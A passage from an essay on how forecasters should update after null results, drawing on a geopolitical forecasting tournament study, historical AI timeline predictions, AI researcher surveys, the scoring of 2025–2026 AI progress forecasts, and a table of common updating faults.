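Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who answered 481 questions in a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and answering 50% every time scores 0.5.

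The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed their credence by 20 points at a time. Those who made small, frequent revisions had an average score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones. Superforecasters revised even more often, making about five forecasts per question and changing their credence by an average of 11 points each time.

People who took small steps were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that smaller steps cause better forecasts. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller steps, the final forecasts got worse. With larger steps, 65% of forecasters would have ended up more accurate, but the average gain was only about 0.3%.

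Like Augenblick and Rabin, the same study found that credences moved too much overall. This result and the recalculation's can both be right, because the recalculation scored only each person's last forecast, while the movement test covers the whole series. Forecasters may have overreacted to weak early news and underreacted to stronger evidence later, as the card experiment would suggest.

Null results were common in this tournament. On 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held. These were questions like whether Bashar al-Assad would stop being president of Syria by a certain date. If he is still in office two weeks before the deadline, the probability that he will leave by then should be very low, even without other news. People who often re-entered the same forecast were slightly less accurate, perhaps because some forgot to allow for the passing time.

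The study supports recalculating the credence after each yearly null and recording even a small fall. It is less useful for a ten-year null, because half of its questions lasted less than three months. Superforecasters' small steps are a result of good forecasting, so they are not a reason to limit the fall in 2037 to 11 points. The last step will be small if the earlier yearly updates were right, but it should be large if the forecaster made none.

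### Is AI always 20 years away?

A common complaint about AI forecasts is that they always put human-level AI about 20 years in the future. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on a database of 95 predictions and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. It found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

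Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* traces that result to a spreadsheet mistake, which they both accept. They thought a column showed who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had reached their prediction. In the corrected data, described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, researchers working on AGI appear more optimistic than other AI researchers.

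The claim that people always predict AI is 20 years away has better support. If everyone had the same calendar date in mind, the predicted wait would shrink by a year every year, and its correlation with the date of the prediction would be −1. A constant answer of "20 years" would show no trend. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of 0.13, which is much closer to a constant wait. However, most of the predictions were made in the decade or two before the analysis, so they are weak evidence about the longer run.

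The famous early predictions give a misleading picture of what most researchers believed. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985, I. J. Good's that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000, and a forecast by Hans Moravec for 2010. The six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' data put AI sooner than later predictions did. But a survey by Donald Michie in the 1970s covered about ten times as many people, and most of them expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted that whole survey as one prediction.

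Published predictions also lean early for reasons unrelated to updating. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The 95 predictions are a small sample, since *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

Even a perfect 20-year pattern wouldn't show that anyone had updated badly. A forecaster with a constant hazard rate, as described earlier, would give the same wait every year. The pattern also combines forecasts from different people. If one person said "20 years" in 1990 and another said it in 2010, neither has failed to learn from a null result. To show such a failure, we would need repeated forecasts from the same people, preferably with probabilities for several dates.

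### Expert surveys since 2016

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by about 2061. That date was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median wait shrank from 45 years to about 38. With a constant hazard rate, six null years would have moved the median date to about 2067. It stayed near 2060, so researchers had become somewhat more optimistic. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The jump suggests that many researchers had updated too little on earlier progress, but the surveys had different respondents, so it doesn't show how any individual updated.

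In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for automating all tasks but 2116 for automating all occupations, a difference of 69 years. Rephrasing the question had about five times the effect of the 13-year update between surveys, which makes that update hard to interpret.

One question from the December 2024 survey may already have an answer. More than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's models seem to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, although formal validation could take several years. If the median researcher had assumed the same chance of a solution each year, they would have put the chance of one by September 2026 at about 4%. That would be a bad miss if the solution holds up, though only on one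 question.

### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months typically took six to eighteen.

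Todd also scored the forecasts he had made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The table gives some of his comparisons.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached by spring 2026 |
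| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both tests, most other panelists had expected even less than Todd. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027, a forecast that will get a Brier score of 1.73 if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up. But Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

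He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On the kind of curve he describes, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

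If two trends seem equally likely to continue, a forecast near the middle can be reasonable, even though it will look too slow if progress follows the faster one. One period in which AI beat nearly every benchmark forecast is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgment than the number of misses suggests.

By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed forecasts about 2025 made in the preceding years and found that most overestimated AI. It notes that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive. The panel asked all its members the same questions, so its results are better evidence about forecasters in general.

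State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 69 graded forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It doesn't state a probability for each forecast, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters were too confident or not confident enough. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each forecast had a 20% chance of coming true, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

### Did earlier null decades make forecasters too skeptical?

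Forecasters who had seen decades of failed AI predictions underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026, but there is only weak evidence that the failures were the cause. Most respondents to Michie's survey already expected a wait of more than 40 years, and researchers in 2016 gave a median wait of 45 years. If null decades had made the field much more skeptical, the typical expected wait should have grown more.

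The decades without AGI before 2020 should not have changed forecasts much. If Davidson's model starts with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, then 64 years of failure lower the chance of AGI in the next 16 years from 13.9% to 8.9%. Anyone who thought in 2020 that AGI was far less likely than that probably had reasons other than the lack of success so far.

Todd's account of his own errors suggests another cause. He was slow to trust strong evidence that progress had sped up, as the card experiment would lead us to expect. The superforecasters may also have carried over a habit of betting against change from geopolitics to AI, where change is common. In the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, the status quo held in 77% of the questions where it could either hold or change, so betting against change was usually right. But the superforecasters may just have known less about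 AI than the researchers did, and Todd's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Three kinds of evidence would make a stronger case that null results had caused too much skepticism:

- The same people's credences fell further after a null period than their own earlier forecast curves implied, and they had no other evidence to explain the difference.
- Events to which they gave a 10% chance happened much more than 10% of the time, across questions that did not all depend on the same advance.
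- Forecasters who had lived through the failures were more skeptical than newcomers who knew as much about current AI.

The first check is mostly impossible for the decades before 2016, because the best-known forecasters gave a date rather than a probability distribution over dates. The second will become possible as the panel's questions reach their deadlines, although many of those questions depend on the same underlying progress.

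### Common faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Ignoring null years | The credence for a fixed deadline stays the same as the deadline approaches, with no good news to offset the lost time |
| Overreacting to each quiet year | Ten yearly updates add up to a larger fall than one calculation for the whole decade |
| Underreacting to the decade | The credence in 2037 is well above the figure in the pre-set update, with no new evidence to explain the gap |
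| Counting the failure twice | The new forecast is below what the conditioning formula gives, and the only reason offered is that the milestone didn't arrive |
| Starting too high | Across many separate questions, credences sink steadily and few of the events happen |
| Becoming too skeptical | Across many separate questions, events with low credences happen more often than those credences imply |
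| Following the mood | Across many questions, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty, and credences keep returning to where they were |
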